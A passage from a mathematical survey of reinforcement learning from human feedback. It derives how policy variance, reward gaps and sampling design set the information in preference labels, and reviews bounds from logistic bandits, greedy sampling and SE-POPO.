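The chi-squared penalty also doesn't account for what the labels show about features. If a reward depends only on politeness and accuracy, and the labelled pairs vary in both, the labels determine the reward of a polite and accurate answer even if the reference policy would almost never write it. The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues accounts for this, while $C^{\pi}$ depends only on the ratio of probabilities. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods have guarantees with tighter coverage measures of this kind, and that their own technique does not appear to allow such guarantees.

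## Why the variance of the reward under the policy measures information (2023 to 2026)

The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues depends on the compared responses only through the design covariance. In the simplest form of RLHF, one policy generates both responses in every pair, so the design covariance measures how much that policy's responses to the same prompt differ.

### Two responses from one policy

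Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be independent draws from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, and let $m(x)$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses to $x$. This average cancels in the feature difference, so

$$D = \big(\phi(x, y_1) - m(x)\big) - \big(\phi(x, y_2) - m(x)\big).$$

Multiplying out $DD^{\top}$ gives two squared terms and two cross terms. Each squared term has the covariance of the features as its expected value, and the cross terms average to zero because the draws are independent. Therefore

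$$\mathbb{E}\big[DD^{\top} \mid x\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(\phi(x, y)\big).$$

From here on, $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi$ and $\mathrm{Var}_\pi$ stand for the covariance and variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The expected design covariance is then $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)$. Differences between prompts contribute nothing to it, so if a policy always writes ten lines about law and two about cooking, its pairs contain no information about how labellers value length.

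For any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^{\top}\phi(x, y)$ is itself a reward function, the one with parameters $v$. The identity then reads

$$v^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma]\,v = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(v^{\top}\phi).$$

The labels determine a direction well if the reward it defines varies a lot among the policy's answers to the same prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the one-dimensional version of the identity, in which the variance of a reward is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws.

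The information matrix has the extra factor $p(1-p)$ for each pair. For small reward gaps this factor is close to 1/4, so

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi).$$

Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4, the right-hand side is also an upper limit on the information in every direction. A pair with a reward gap of 1 contributes 21% less information than under the approximation, and a pair with a gap of 2 contributes 58% less.

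In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derive the information matrix for any sampling distribution and for rewards that may be nonlinear. The gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters replaces $\phi$. They conclude that a label is most useful when the two responses have nearly equal rewards, which makes $p(1-p)$ large, and very different gradients.

### Features, rewards and errors

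The identity holds for every direction $v$, and three choices of what to put into it are easy to confuse.

| What varies under the policy | What its variance measures |
|---|---|
| The features $\phi$ | Information about all parameters |
| The true reward $r$ | Information about the scale of the reward |
| The error $\hat r - r$ | The accuracy of the fitted reward, which the confidence region bounds |

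To see why the variance of the true reward concerns only the scale, suppose that we know the reward up to a factor $c$, so that the gaps are $c\,g$ with known $g$, and the true value is $c = 1$. A label on a pair with gap $g$ carries information $p(1-p)$ about the gap. The gap changes by $g$ per unit of $c$, so the label carries $g^2 p(1-p)$ about $c$. Averaged over pairs, this is the scale information

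$$\theta^{*\top} I\,\theta^{*} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,g^2\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r),$$

where the approximation again holds for small gaps.

Setting $v = \hat\theta - \theta^{*}$ gives the variance of the reward error. The confidence region bounds the squared error in the reward gap between two responses, averaged over the labelled pairs. If the error is held fixed and new pairs are drawn from the same policy, the expected value of that average is $2\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat r - r)$. An error that depends only on the prompt cancels in the gap.

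A policy can have zero reward variance and still produce informative labels. Suppose A, B and C have the same true reward and a policy writes each of them a third of the time. Then $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)$ is zero, and there is no scale to estimate. Each label is equally likely to favour either response, but 1,000 labels still determine each of the three reward gaps with a standard error of 0.11. With the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the same number of labels gives a standard error of 0.13 for neighbouring responses and 0.15 for A against C. The gaps are easier to estimate when the rewards are equal because $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum for every pair. Estimating the gaps requires variation in the features.

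### A, B and C under two policies

Return to rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Under the uniform policy, a third of the pairs consist of two copies of the same response, 4/9 have a gap of 1, and 2/9 have a gap of 2. The scale information per label is

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 0.197 \cdot 1^2 + \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot 0.105\cdot 2^2 = 0.18.$$

A second policy writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. Of its pairs, 81.5% contain the same response twice, 9.5% have a gap of 1, and 9% have a gap of 2.

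| | Uniform policy | Policy that writes A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Half the variance (small-gap formula) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Exact scale information per label | 0.18 | 0.056 |
| Labels for a scale accurate to ±10% | about 2,130 | about 6,800 |
| Standard error of the gap A–B, 1,000 labels | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Standard error of the gap A–C, 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.31 |
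| Standard error of the gap B–C, 1,000 labels | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The concentrated policy needs 3.2 times as many labels to estimate the scale with the same accuracy. It needs 8.2 times as many to estimate the gap between B and C, because it rarely produces either. A language model seldom writes the same long answer twice, but two answers that differ only in wording have the same effect as a repeated answer if the labellers are indifferent between them. As training concentrates a policy on responses that already score highly, pairs drawn from it become less informative about other responses.

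The small-gap formula overstates the scale information by a factor of 1.8 for the uniform policy and 2.0 for the other policy. It uses $g^2/4$ for every pair, but the exact amount is $g^2 p(1-p)$.

| Reward gap | Win probability | Small-gap formula | Exact scale information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
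| 4 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 9.00 | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative of $g^2 s(g)(1 - s(g))$ to zero gives $g\tanh(g/2) = 2$, so the peak is at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier result that a label is most informative about a gap when the gap is zero, because that result concerns the absolute error, while scale information concerns the error as a share of the gap. An error of 10% is only 0.05 for a gap of 0.5, compared with 0.24 for a gap of 2.4, so the smaller gap must be estimated much more precisely to reach the same relative error.

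More reward variance therefore increases the scale information only up to a point. Doubling the three rewards to 2, 0 and −2 quadruples the variance under the uniform policy but raises the scale information only from 0.18 to 0.25. With rewards of 4, 0 and −4, the variance is 16 times the original, but the scale information falls to 0.13, below the original 0.18.

### Responses from two policies

Datasets often pair responses from different models, or from an old and a new version of one model. Let $y_1$ come from $\pi_1$ and $y_2$ independently from $\pi_2$, with average features $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$. The averages no longer cancel, and the same expansion gives

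$$\mathbb{E}\big[DD^{\top} \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_1}(\phi \mid x) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_2}(\phi \mid x) + \big(m_1(x) - m_2(x)\big)\big(m_1(x) - m_2(x)\big)^{\top}.$$

When the reward gaps are small, the information matrix is approximately a quarter of this expression's average over prompts. If $\pi_1 = \pi_2$, the last term is zero, which gives the earlier identity.

Suppose one policy writes A 90% of the time, another writes C 90% of the time, and each splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two responses. Each policy has a reward variance of 0.23, but their average rewards are 0.85 and −0.85. If each comparison uses one response from each policy, the expected squared reward gap is $0.23 + 0.23 + 1.7^2 = 3.35$, compared with 0.46 when both come from the same policy. The exact scale information is then 0.36 per label, twice that of the uniform policy and 6.4 times that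 of either concentrated policy alone.

However, the gain is confined to one direction. After 1,000 labels from this mixed design, the standard error of the gap between A and B is still 0.24, about the same as under the policy that writes mostly A. For each prompt, the last term in the formula adds information only along $m_1(x) - m_2(x)$. If a stronger model's answers differ from a weaker model's in the same way on every prompt, for example by being longer, comparisons between the two models add information mainly about the value of that difference. If the average difference varies across prompts, the term adds information along more directions.

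Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) give a similar decomposition for text-to-image models in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. $K$ policies each write an image prompt, and a user picks the best of the resulting images. They split the approximate information in one choice into the covariances within the policies and the outer products of the differences between policies. They conclude that the policies should differ from each other as well as vary individually.

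Their formula for pairs gives each covariance a weight of 1/2 and the difference term a weight of 1/4, but their starting definition gives 1/4 for both, as does the formula above. The results differ because their proof treats an option's features as independent of themselves, which replaces the mean of a square with the square of a mean. For $K$ options, the covariances should have weight $(K-1)/K^2$ instead of $1/K$. With the four options in their experiments, the printed formula makes this weight a third too large, so a design based on it undervalues differences between policies.

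They also replace every choice probability with $1/K$. For pairs, they justify this with a symmetric prior on the parameters, under which each option wins half the time on average. But the information depends on $p(1-p)$, whose average is 1/4 minus the variance of $p$, so even under this prior, 1/4 is an approximation for small reward gaps.

### What an error in the reward costs

The error variance also determines how much worse the trained policy is under the KL-regularised objective. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true reward of a policy minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula for the best policy $\pi^{*}$ can be solved for the reward, as in direct preference optimization, and substituting the result into $J$ gives

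$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The first term is the same for all policies, so the loss is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the objective with the learned reward $\hat r$, and let $e = \hat r - r$. Dividing the two exponential formulas shows that $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi^{*}\exp(e/\beta)$, and for each prompt

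$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]}{\beta} - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big].$$

Shift $e$ so that its mean under $\pi^{*}$ is zero, which changes neither policy. If $e$ is small compared with $\beta$, the first term is about $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{*}}(e)/\beta^2$ and the second about half of that. This leaves

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{*}}(\hat r - r)}{2\beta}.$$

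Halving the error in the reward thus reduces the loss to a quarter. For A, B and C, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the approximation is accurate only when the errors are small.

| Error in the learned reward | Approximate loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| A overrated by 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| C overrated by 0.3 | 0.0037 | 0.0043 |
| A overrated by 4 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| C overrated by 4 | 0.66 | 1.61 |

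The approximation uses the variance under $\pi^{*}$, but a large error changes the policy and therefore the variance. When A is overrated, the policy produces almost nothing else, so the error hardly varies among its responses. Overrating C raises the probability of C from 0.09 to 0.84, and the variance of the error is greatest in between, when that probability is one half.

Feng and colleagues obtain the same curvature by differentiating $J$ with respect to the parameters. At the optimum, the first derivative is zero and the second is $-1/\beta$ times the within-prompt covariance of the reward gradients under $\pi^{*}$. An error therefore lowers the reward in the directions where these gradients vary across the best policy's responses. By the identity, pairs drawn from that policy also determine those directions well.

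This makes the loss easy to compute when the pairs come from a policy close to $\pi^{*}$ and the gaps are small. The covariance of the MLE is then about $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(\phi)^{-1}/n$, so the expected error variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{*}}(\hat r - r)\big] \approx \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(\phi)^{-1}\Big) = \frac{2d}{n}, \qquad \text{and the expected loss is about } \frac{d}{\beta n}.$$

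The covariance of the features cancels, so the expected loss depends on the features only through the number of parameters $d$, counting only the directions that comparisons can determine. With $d = 768$, $\beta = 1$ and 74,000 comparisons, the expected loss is about 0.01. The loss is $1/(\beta n)$ times a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, so it varies little relative to its mean when $d$ is large. By a tail bound that Feng and colleagues use, the probability that the loss exceeds its mean by more than 20% is at most about 0.1%.

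The formula is valid only when the typical error $\sqrt{2d/n}$ is small compared with $\beta$, so $n$ must be well above $2d/\beta^2$. For 768 features, this threshold is about 1,500 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and about 154,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

If another policy wrote the responses, or if the gaps are not small, the expected loss for large $n$ is $\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(\phi)\,I^{-1}\big)/(2\beta n)$, where $I$ is the information matrix of the actual pairs. For A, B and C with $\beta = 1$, the small-gap formula gives a loss of $2/n$. Pairs from $\pi^{*}$ give $3.2/n$, because the gaps are as large as 2. Pairs from the policy that writes A 90% of the time give $8.8/n$. Pairs from the uniform policy give only $2.2/n$, so the best policy is not necessarily the best source of comparisons, even for finding that policy.

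### Faster rates without pessimism

A loss of order $1/n$ is much better than the $\sqrt{d/n}$ that Zhu and colleagues proved unavoidable, but the two results measure different losses. In their lower-bound construction, choosing the wrong one of two responses gives a loss equal to the small gap $\Delta$ between their rewards. Under the KL-regularised objective, if the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the best policy gives each a probability close to one half. Mistaking a gap of $\Delta$ for one of $-\Delta$ then gives a loss of only about $\Delta^2/(2\beta)$, which is of order $d/(\beta n)$ when $\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

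Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this observation to prove finite-sample guarantees in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Greedy sampling is their name for the ordinary RLHF recipe of optimising the policy for the MLE reward, with no confidence region. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of $N$ functions and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than about 73% of the time.

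For a fixed dataset, their theorem guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\,C_0\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The coefficient $C_0$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which any pair of responses is more likely under the reference policy than under the distribution that produced the data. It equals 1 if the reference policy generated both responses. Halving the bound on the loss requires twice as many labels, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ would require four times as many.

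The proof follows the derivation above. It reaches the variance of the reward error under a policy between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$ and replaces it by the mean square, which is at least as large. It then relates this policy to the one that produced the data, using the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward in the class changes the probability of a response under the reference policy by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ in either direction, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every policy that training could return.

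The weakness of this argument is its exponential constant. With a million candidate rewards, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C_0 = 1$, the theorem requires about 20,000 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and about 13 trillion at $\beta = 0.1$. The exponent is larger than it needs to be. Only one of the two responses in the pair changes policy at that step, so $e^{1/\beta}$ would be enough, which would lower the second figure to about 600 million. The proof also contains an error that makes the constant too small. When it converts squared errors in win probabilities into squared errors in reward gaps, it divides by the slope of the logistic function once instead of twice. Correcting this raises the number of comparisons by a factor of about four, but neither change affects the rate.

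Wu and colleagues also analyse an online algorithm. Each round draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a label, refits the reward and updates the policy. They bound the regret, the sum of the losses over $T$ rounds. If the loss after $t$ labels is about $d/(\beta t)$, summing over the rounds gives roughly $(d/\beta)\log T$, and their bound has a similar form:

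$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\; d_E\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

Here $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can still be poorly predicted from earlier ones. For linear rewards it is of order $d\log T$, so the bound grows like the square of $\log T$. The theorem in the main text states the exponential factor as $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof gives the larger factor shown here.

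Algorithms for such problems usually add a bonus for uncertain responses to keep sampling them. H. Zhao and colleagues had proved logarithmic regret with such a bonus earlier in 2025, and Q. Zhao and colleagues had proved the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for fixed datasets with pessimism. Greedy sampling needs neither a bonus nor pessimism, because the KL penalty keeps each response's probability above a fixed fraction of its probability under the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ that guaranteed fraction is only 0.005%, which helps explain the size of the constants.

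In simulations with linear rewards, six possible responses and $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the algorithms with a bonus, but regret grew at a similar rate for all of them. Wu and colleagues repeated the greedy runs with $\beta$ as low as 1/3. They did not test greedy sampling on a language model.

Pessimism is still needed in the four-response example, where one unlucky label distorted the MLE. The fourth response never appeared in the data, so if the reference policy can generate it, $C_0$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

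### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues also study reward variance, but for its effect on how quickly a policy improves once the reward model is finished. They show that policy training is slow when the learned reward has low variance. This result concerns gradients and would hold even if the learned reward were exact.

The mechanism is visible in a policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. The derivative of the average learned reward with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

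$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\hat r(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big).$$

If all probable responses score nearly the same, the second factor is small for them. For improbable responses the first factor is small. The squared length of the gradient is therefore at most the variance of the learned reward. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

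$$\big(\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r)\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and its constants depend on the network and the response length.

Their second theorem shows that a reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly. Another reward model can train it fast while ordering only a fraction $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of the pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. A model has this accuracy if it ranks the best response above all others but gets every other pair wrong. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters confirmed the role of variance, and that in some cases training on a learned reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true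 reward.

Rescaling the reward shows that this effect is separate from the information in labels. Suppose the learned rewards of A, B and C are 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The ranking is correct, but without a KL penalty training takes 100 times as long as with 1, 0 and −1. Multiplying the rewards by 100 removes the slowdown without any new labels. For this reason, Razin and colleagues normalise rewards before comparing their variances. The true reward cannot be rescaled, because the noise in the labellers' choices fixes its scale. If the true rewards of A, B and C were 0.01 apart, labellers would choose A over B only 50.2% of the time, and estimating the scale to within ±10% under the uniform policy would take about 11.5 million labels.

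## Large reward gaps and their cost in labels (2020 to 2026)

Each label adds $p(1-p)$ to the information about a reward gap, so near-certain choices contribute little. In terms of the gap $g$,

$$p(1-p) = \frac{e^{-g}}{(1 + e^{-g})^2}.$$

For positive $g$ this lies between $e^{-g}/4$ and $e^{-g}$, so for large gaps each further unit divides the information by about $e$.

| Reward gap | Win probability | $p(1-p)$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | Square of the previous column |
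|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$. If one response wins all of 1,000 comparisons, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is above 5.8, but we cannot tell from the labels whether it is 7, 10 or 20.

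The squared column is the factor $1/\gamma^2$ in the guaranteed ellipsoid when $R_{\max}$ equals the gap. This factor applies even if every compared pair has a gap of 1. Some of the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$ therefore arises because near-certain labels contain little information, and some comes only from the proof. Work on logistic bandits from 2020 on removed much of the latter.

### Weighting each comparison by its own curvature

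In a logistic bandit, a learner repeatedly picks an action with feature vector $x$ and sees a success with probability $s(\theta^{\top}x)$. With a feature difference $D$ in place of $x$, this is the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, replaced the single worst-case curvature by the curvature at each observation. In the notation of comparisons, their matrix is

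$$H(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\theta^{\top}D_i)\big(1 - s(\theta^{\top}D_i)\big)\,D_iD_i^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

which is $n$ times the information matrix plus a regularisation term.

The label noise is $S = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)D_i$. Each $y_i - p_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so for fixed pairs the covariance of $S$ is $H(\theta^{*}) - \lambda I$. The expected value of $\|S\|^2_{H(\theta^{*})^{-1}}$ is then at most $d$, whatever the reward gaps are, because each pair contributes the same factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ to the noise covariance and to the curvature $H(\theta^{*})$. The earlier proof divided the largest possible noise by the smallest possible curvature.

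A confidence region also requires this bound to hold with high probability when earlier labels influence which pairs are chosen. Faury and his co-authors proved a new martingale inequality that, unlike the standard one, uses the actual variance of each label. With $\lambda$ of order $d\log n$, it limits the norm of $S$ to order $\sqrt{d\log n}$.

The remaining step turns the noise into an error in $\theta$, and for this the curvature must not change too abruptly between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^{*}$. The second derivative of the logistic function is never larger in size than the first, a property called self-concordance. Moving a gap by one unit can therefore divide the curvature by at most $e$. Averaged over the interval between two gaps that differ by $u$, the curvature is at least $1/(1+u)$ times its value at either end. Two allowed gaps differ by at most $2R_{\max}$, so if $\hat\theta$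 respects the limit on the rewards,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|_{H(\theta^{*})} \;\le\; (1 + 2R_{\max})\,\big(\|S\|_{H(\theta^{*})^{-1}} + \text{a regularisation term}\big).$$

The dependence on the range is now polynomial instead of exponential. The resulting region is narrow in directions where the labels were uncertain and wide where they were predictable. It is not an ellipsoid, because $H$ changes with the candidate $\theta$.

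How much the new bound helps depends on the range. Suppose all compared pairs have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithms and regularisation, the old bound on the typical gap error is $\sqrt{d/n}$ times $1/\gamma$, and the new one is $\sqrt{d/n}$ times $(1 + 2R_{\max})/\sqrt{0.197}$. For $R_{\max} = 10$, these factors are 22,000 and 47. For $R_{\max} = 2$, as in the running example, they are 9.5 and 11, so the new bound is slightly looser. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment, where $\gamma$ was about $10^{-101}$, the factor falls from $10^{101}$ to more than 900. With their 74,000 comparisons and 768 features, the new bound on a typical gap error is still more than 90.

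The factor $1 + 2R_{\max}$ is itself pessimistic, because it allows for the largest possible difference between two gaps. When the errors in the gaps are small, the same argument gives a factor close to 1.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, made the region easier to compute. The original region is not convex, so it is hard to search for the most favourable parameter. They enclosed it in the set of all $\theta$ whose regularised log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. This larger set is convex, and the errors it allows in the $H(\theta^{*})$ norm are still of order $\sqrt{d\log n}$. It has the same form as the likelihood region of Lee, Yun and Jun.

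### Which part of the bandit bounds improved

Bandit papers bound the regret over $T$ rounds, measured here against always choosing the best action. In these papers, $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over all allowed actions and parameters, so $\kappa = 1/\gamma$. Faury and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ is large in ordinary applications. If users click on an advertisement once in 1,000 views, $\kappa$ is already about 1,000.

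The table ignores logarithms. Its last column takes $d = 1$, $T = 10^6$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and others, 2010 | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | 1,000,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, first algorithm | $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | 31,600 |
| Faury and colleagues, second algorithm | $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^2$ | 2,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues | $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_{*}}$ plus a term between $d^2$ and $\kappa d^2$ | 33 to 1,032 |

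The first bound is uninformative because it exceeds one lost success per round, the most anyone can lose. In the bound for the second 2020 algorithm, $\kappa$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$ and appears only in a term that grows as $(\log T)^2$. In the last row, $\kappa_{*}$ is the value of $1/(p(1-p))$ at the best action, here also 1,000, and flatness near that action now reduces the main term. Abeille and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for long horizons. It shows that every problem has a nearby one such that no method can have smaller regret than this on both.

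The sigmoid's flatness helps because these papers measure loss in terms of success probability. After $n$ labels on one action, the standard error of its reward is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope, $p(1-p)$, gives the standard error of its success probability, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 labels at $p = 0.5$, the standard errors are 0.06 for the reward and 0.016 for the probability. At $p = 0.99$, the reward's standard error rises to 0.32, while the probability's falls to 0.003.

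The remaining term with $\kappa$ comes from what Abeille and his co-authors call detrimental arms, actions that almost never succeed, so their outcomes contain little information. If there are few of them, or if the set of actions is a ball, the learner discards them quickly and $\kappa$ drops out of this term as well, but it stays when the set of actions is unfavourable.

### Why online RLHF kept the exponential factor

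RLHF measures the loss in reward, so a small error in a win probability has to be converted back. For a pair with true gap $g$,

$$\text{error in the gap} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{error in the win probability}}{s(g)\,(1 - s(g))},$$

and at a gap of 10 this multiplies the error by 22,000. The conversion does no harm if the compared responses have similar rewards. Much therefore depends on which model writes the second response.

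*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the loss of direct preference optimization. Two similar methods, VPO and SELM, appeared at about the same time. All three fit the reward optimistically, by maximising the log-likelihood plus a multiple of the best policy's value under the fitted reward. Responses with uncertain rewards therefore receive high estimates, and the policy tries them. The guarantees for all three methods contain a factor exponential in the reward range.

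XPO and SELM compare one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's answer has reward 0, and the current policy alternates between two answers with rewards 8 and 10. These beat the reference answer with probabilities 0.99966 and 0.99995. Estimating the gap of 2 between them with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 200,000 comparisons with the reference answer, but only 38 if labellers compare the two answers directly. As the policy improves, comparisons with the reference answer become less informative.

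Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, credit Xie and colleagues with the open question of whether any online RLHF algorithm can remain sample-efficient when the reward range is large. They say Xie and colleagues conjectured that the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$ might be unavoidable. Chen, Chen and colleagues answer the question with SE-POPO, an algorithm whose number of labels grows polynomially with $R_{\max}$.

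### How SE-POPO works

SE-POPO runs a subroutine, POPO, about $R_{\max}$ times. Each run has a fixed opponent, the comparison sampler $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$. The sampler is the reference policy in the first run and the policy returned by the previous run in every later one. Each run has $T$ rounds, and each round has three steps.

1. For a random prompt, the current policy writes one response and the sampler writes the other.
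2. A labeller chooses between them.
3. The algorithm refits the reward to all labels of the run and updates the policy.

The refitted reward maximises

$$\ell(r) + \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_r,\;y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[s\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood and $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$ under the KL-regularised objective. The second term is the bonus. In the earlier methods it was the expected reward of $\pi_r$, and here it is the probability that $\pi_r$ beats the sampler. A response that already wins 99.9% of the time can raise this bonus by at most 0.001, however large its reward might be, so the algorithm has little reason to explore it further. POPO returns a random choice among the policies of its $T$ rounds.

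Chen and colleagues first bound the preference regret, which counts how much less often the policy beats the sampler than the best response would. For a class of $N$ reward functions and failure probability $\delta$, its average over the $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(T/d)\,\log(N/\delta)}{T}},$$

plus a term proportional to $\beta$. No exponential appears, because nothing has been converted into rewards yet. (The theorem as printed sets the weight $\alpha$ to the reciprocal of what the proof needs. It should grow roughly like $\sqrt T$.)

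A lemma then does the conversion. Let $y^{*}$ be the best response to a prompt, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the sampler's. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

$$r(y^{*}) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^{*} \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The proof distinguishes three cases. By assumption, $y$ beats $y'$ at most 73% of the time. If $y^{*}$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, and the right-hand side is at least $R_{\max}$, which no gap can exceed. The same holds if $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45% of the time, because $y^{*}$ beats $y'$ at least half the time. In the remaining case, both gaps to $y'$ lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The logistic function has a slope of at least 0.149 there, so converting a difference in win probability into a difference in reward multiplies it by less than 7.

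The lemma needs this assumption. If the rewards are 0 for the sampler's response $y'$, 8 for the policy's response $y$ and 10 for the best response $y^{*}$, then $y$ is 2 units worse than $y^{*}$ and its probability of beating $y'$ is only 0.0003 lower. However, this policy has already gained 8 units over the sampler, and it becomes the sampler for the next run. The algorithm therefore makes progress whether or not the assumption holds. On each prompt, the new response either beats the old sampler's by more than 1 unit or is covered by the lemma, which limits how often it can be much worse than the best response.

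After about $R_{\max}$ runs, the sampler is within 1 of the best response on all but a fraction of the prompts of order $R_{\max}^2\,\eta$. No response can then beat it by more than 1 on the other prompts, so the lemma applies to them. Each exceptional prompt can cost up to $R_{\max}$, which gives a final loss of order $R_{\max}^3\,\eta$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$, solving for $T$ and multiplying by the number of runs yields a total of

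$$n \;\approx\; \frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, up to logarithms.

The seventh power also requires many labels. Ignoring constants, $R_{\max}^7$ exceeds $e^{R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 21.5, where the better response loses about once in two billion comparisons. It exceeds $e^{2R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 6.6. The theorem establishes how the number of labels grows with $R_{\max}$, but gives little guidance for a realistic label budget.

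Two assumptions also limit it. First, it assumes that win probabilities, not rewards, are linear in $d$ known features, so a reward that is linear in 768 features does not satisfy the assumption with $d = 768$. An appendix replaces $d$ with a more general coefficient but does not calculate it for linear rewards, and that coefficient could reintroduce an exponential factor. Second, the proof needs $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. At the experiments' value of $\beta = 0.1$ and $R_{\max} = 10$, the neglected term is of order $\beta R_{\max}^3 = 100$ times a KL divergence, far more than the largest possible loss.

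### What the experiments tested

Chen and his co-authors trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three iterations, using a reward model instead of human labellers. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus.

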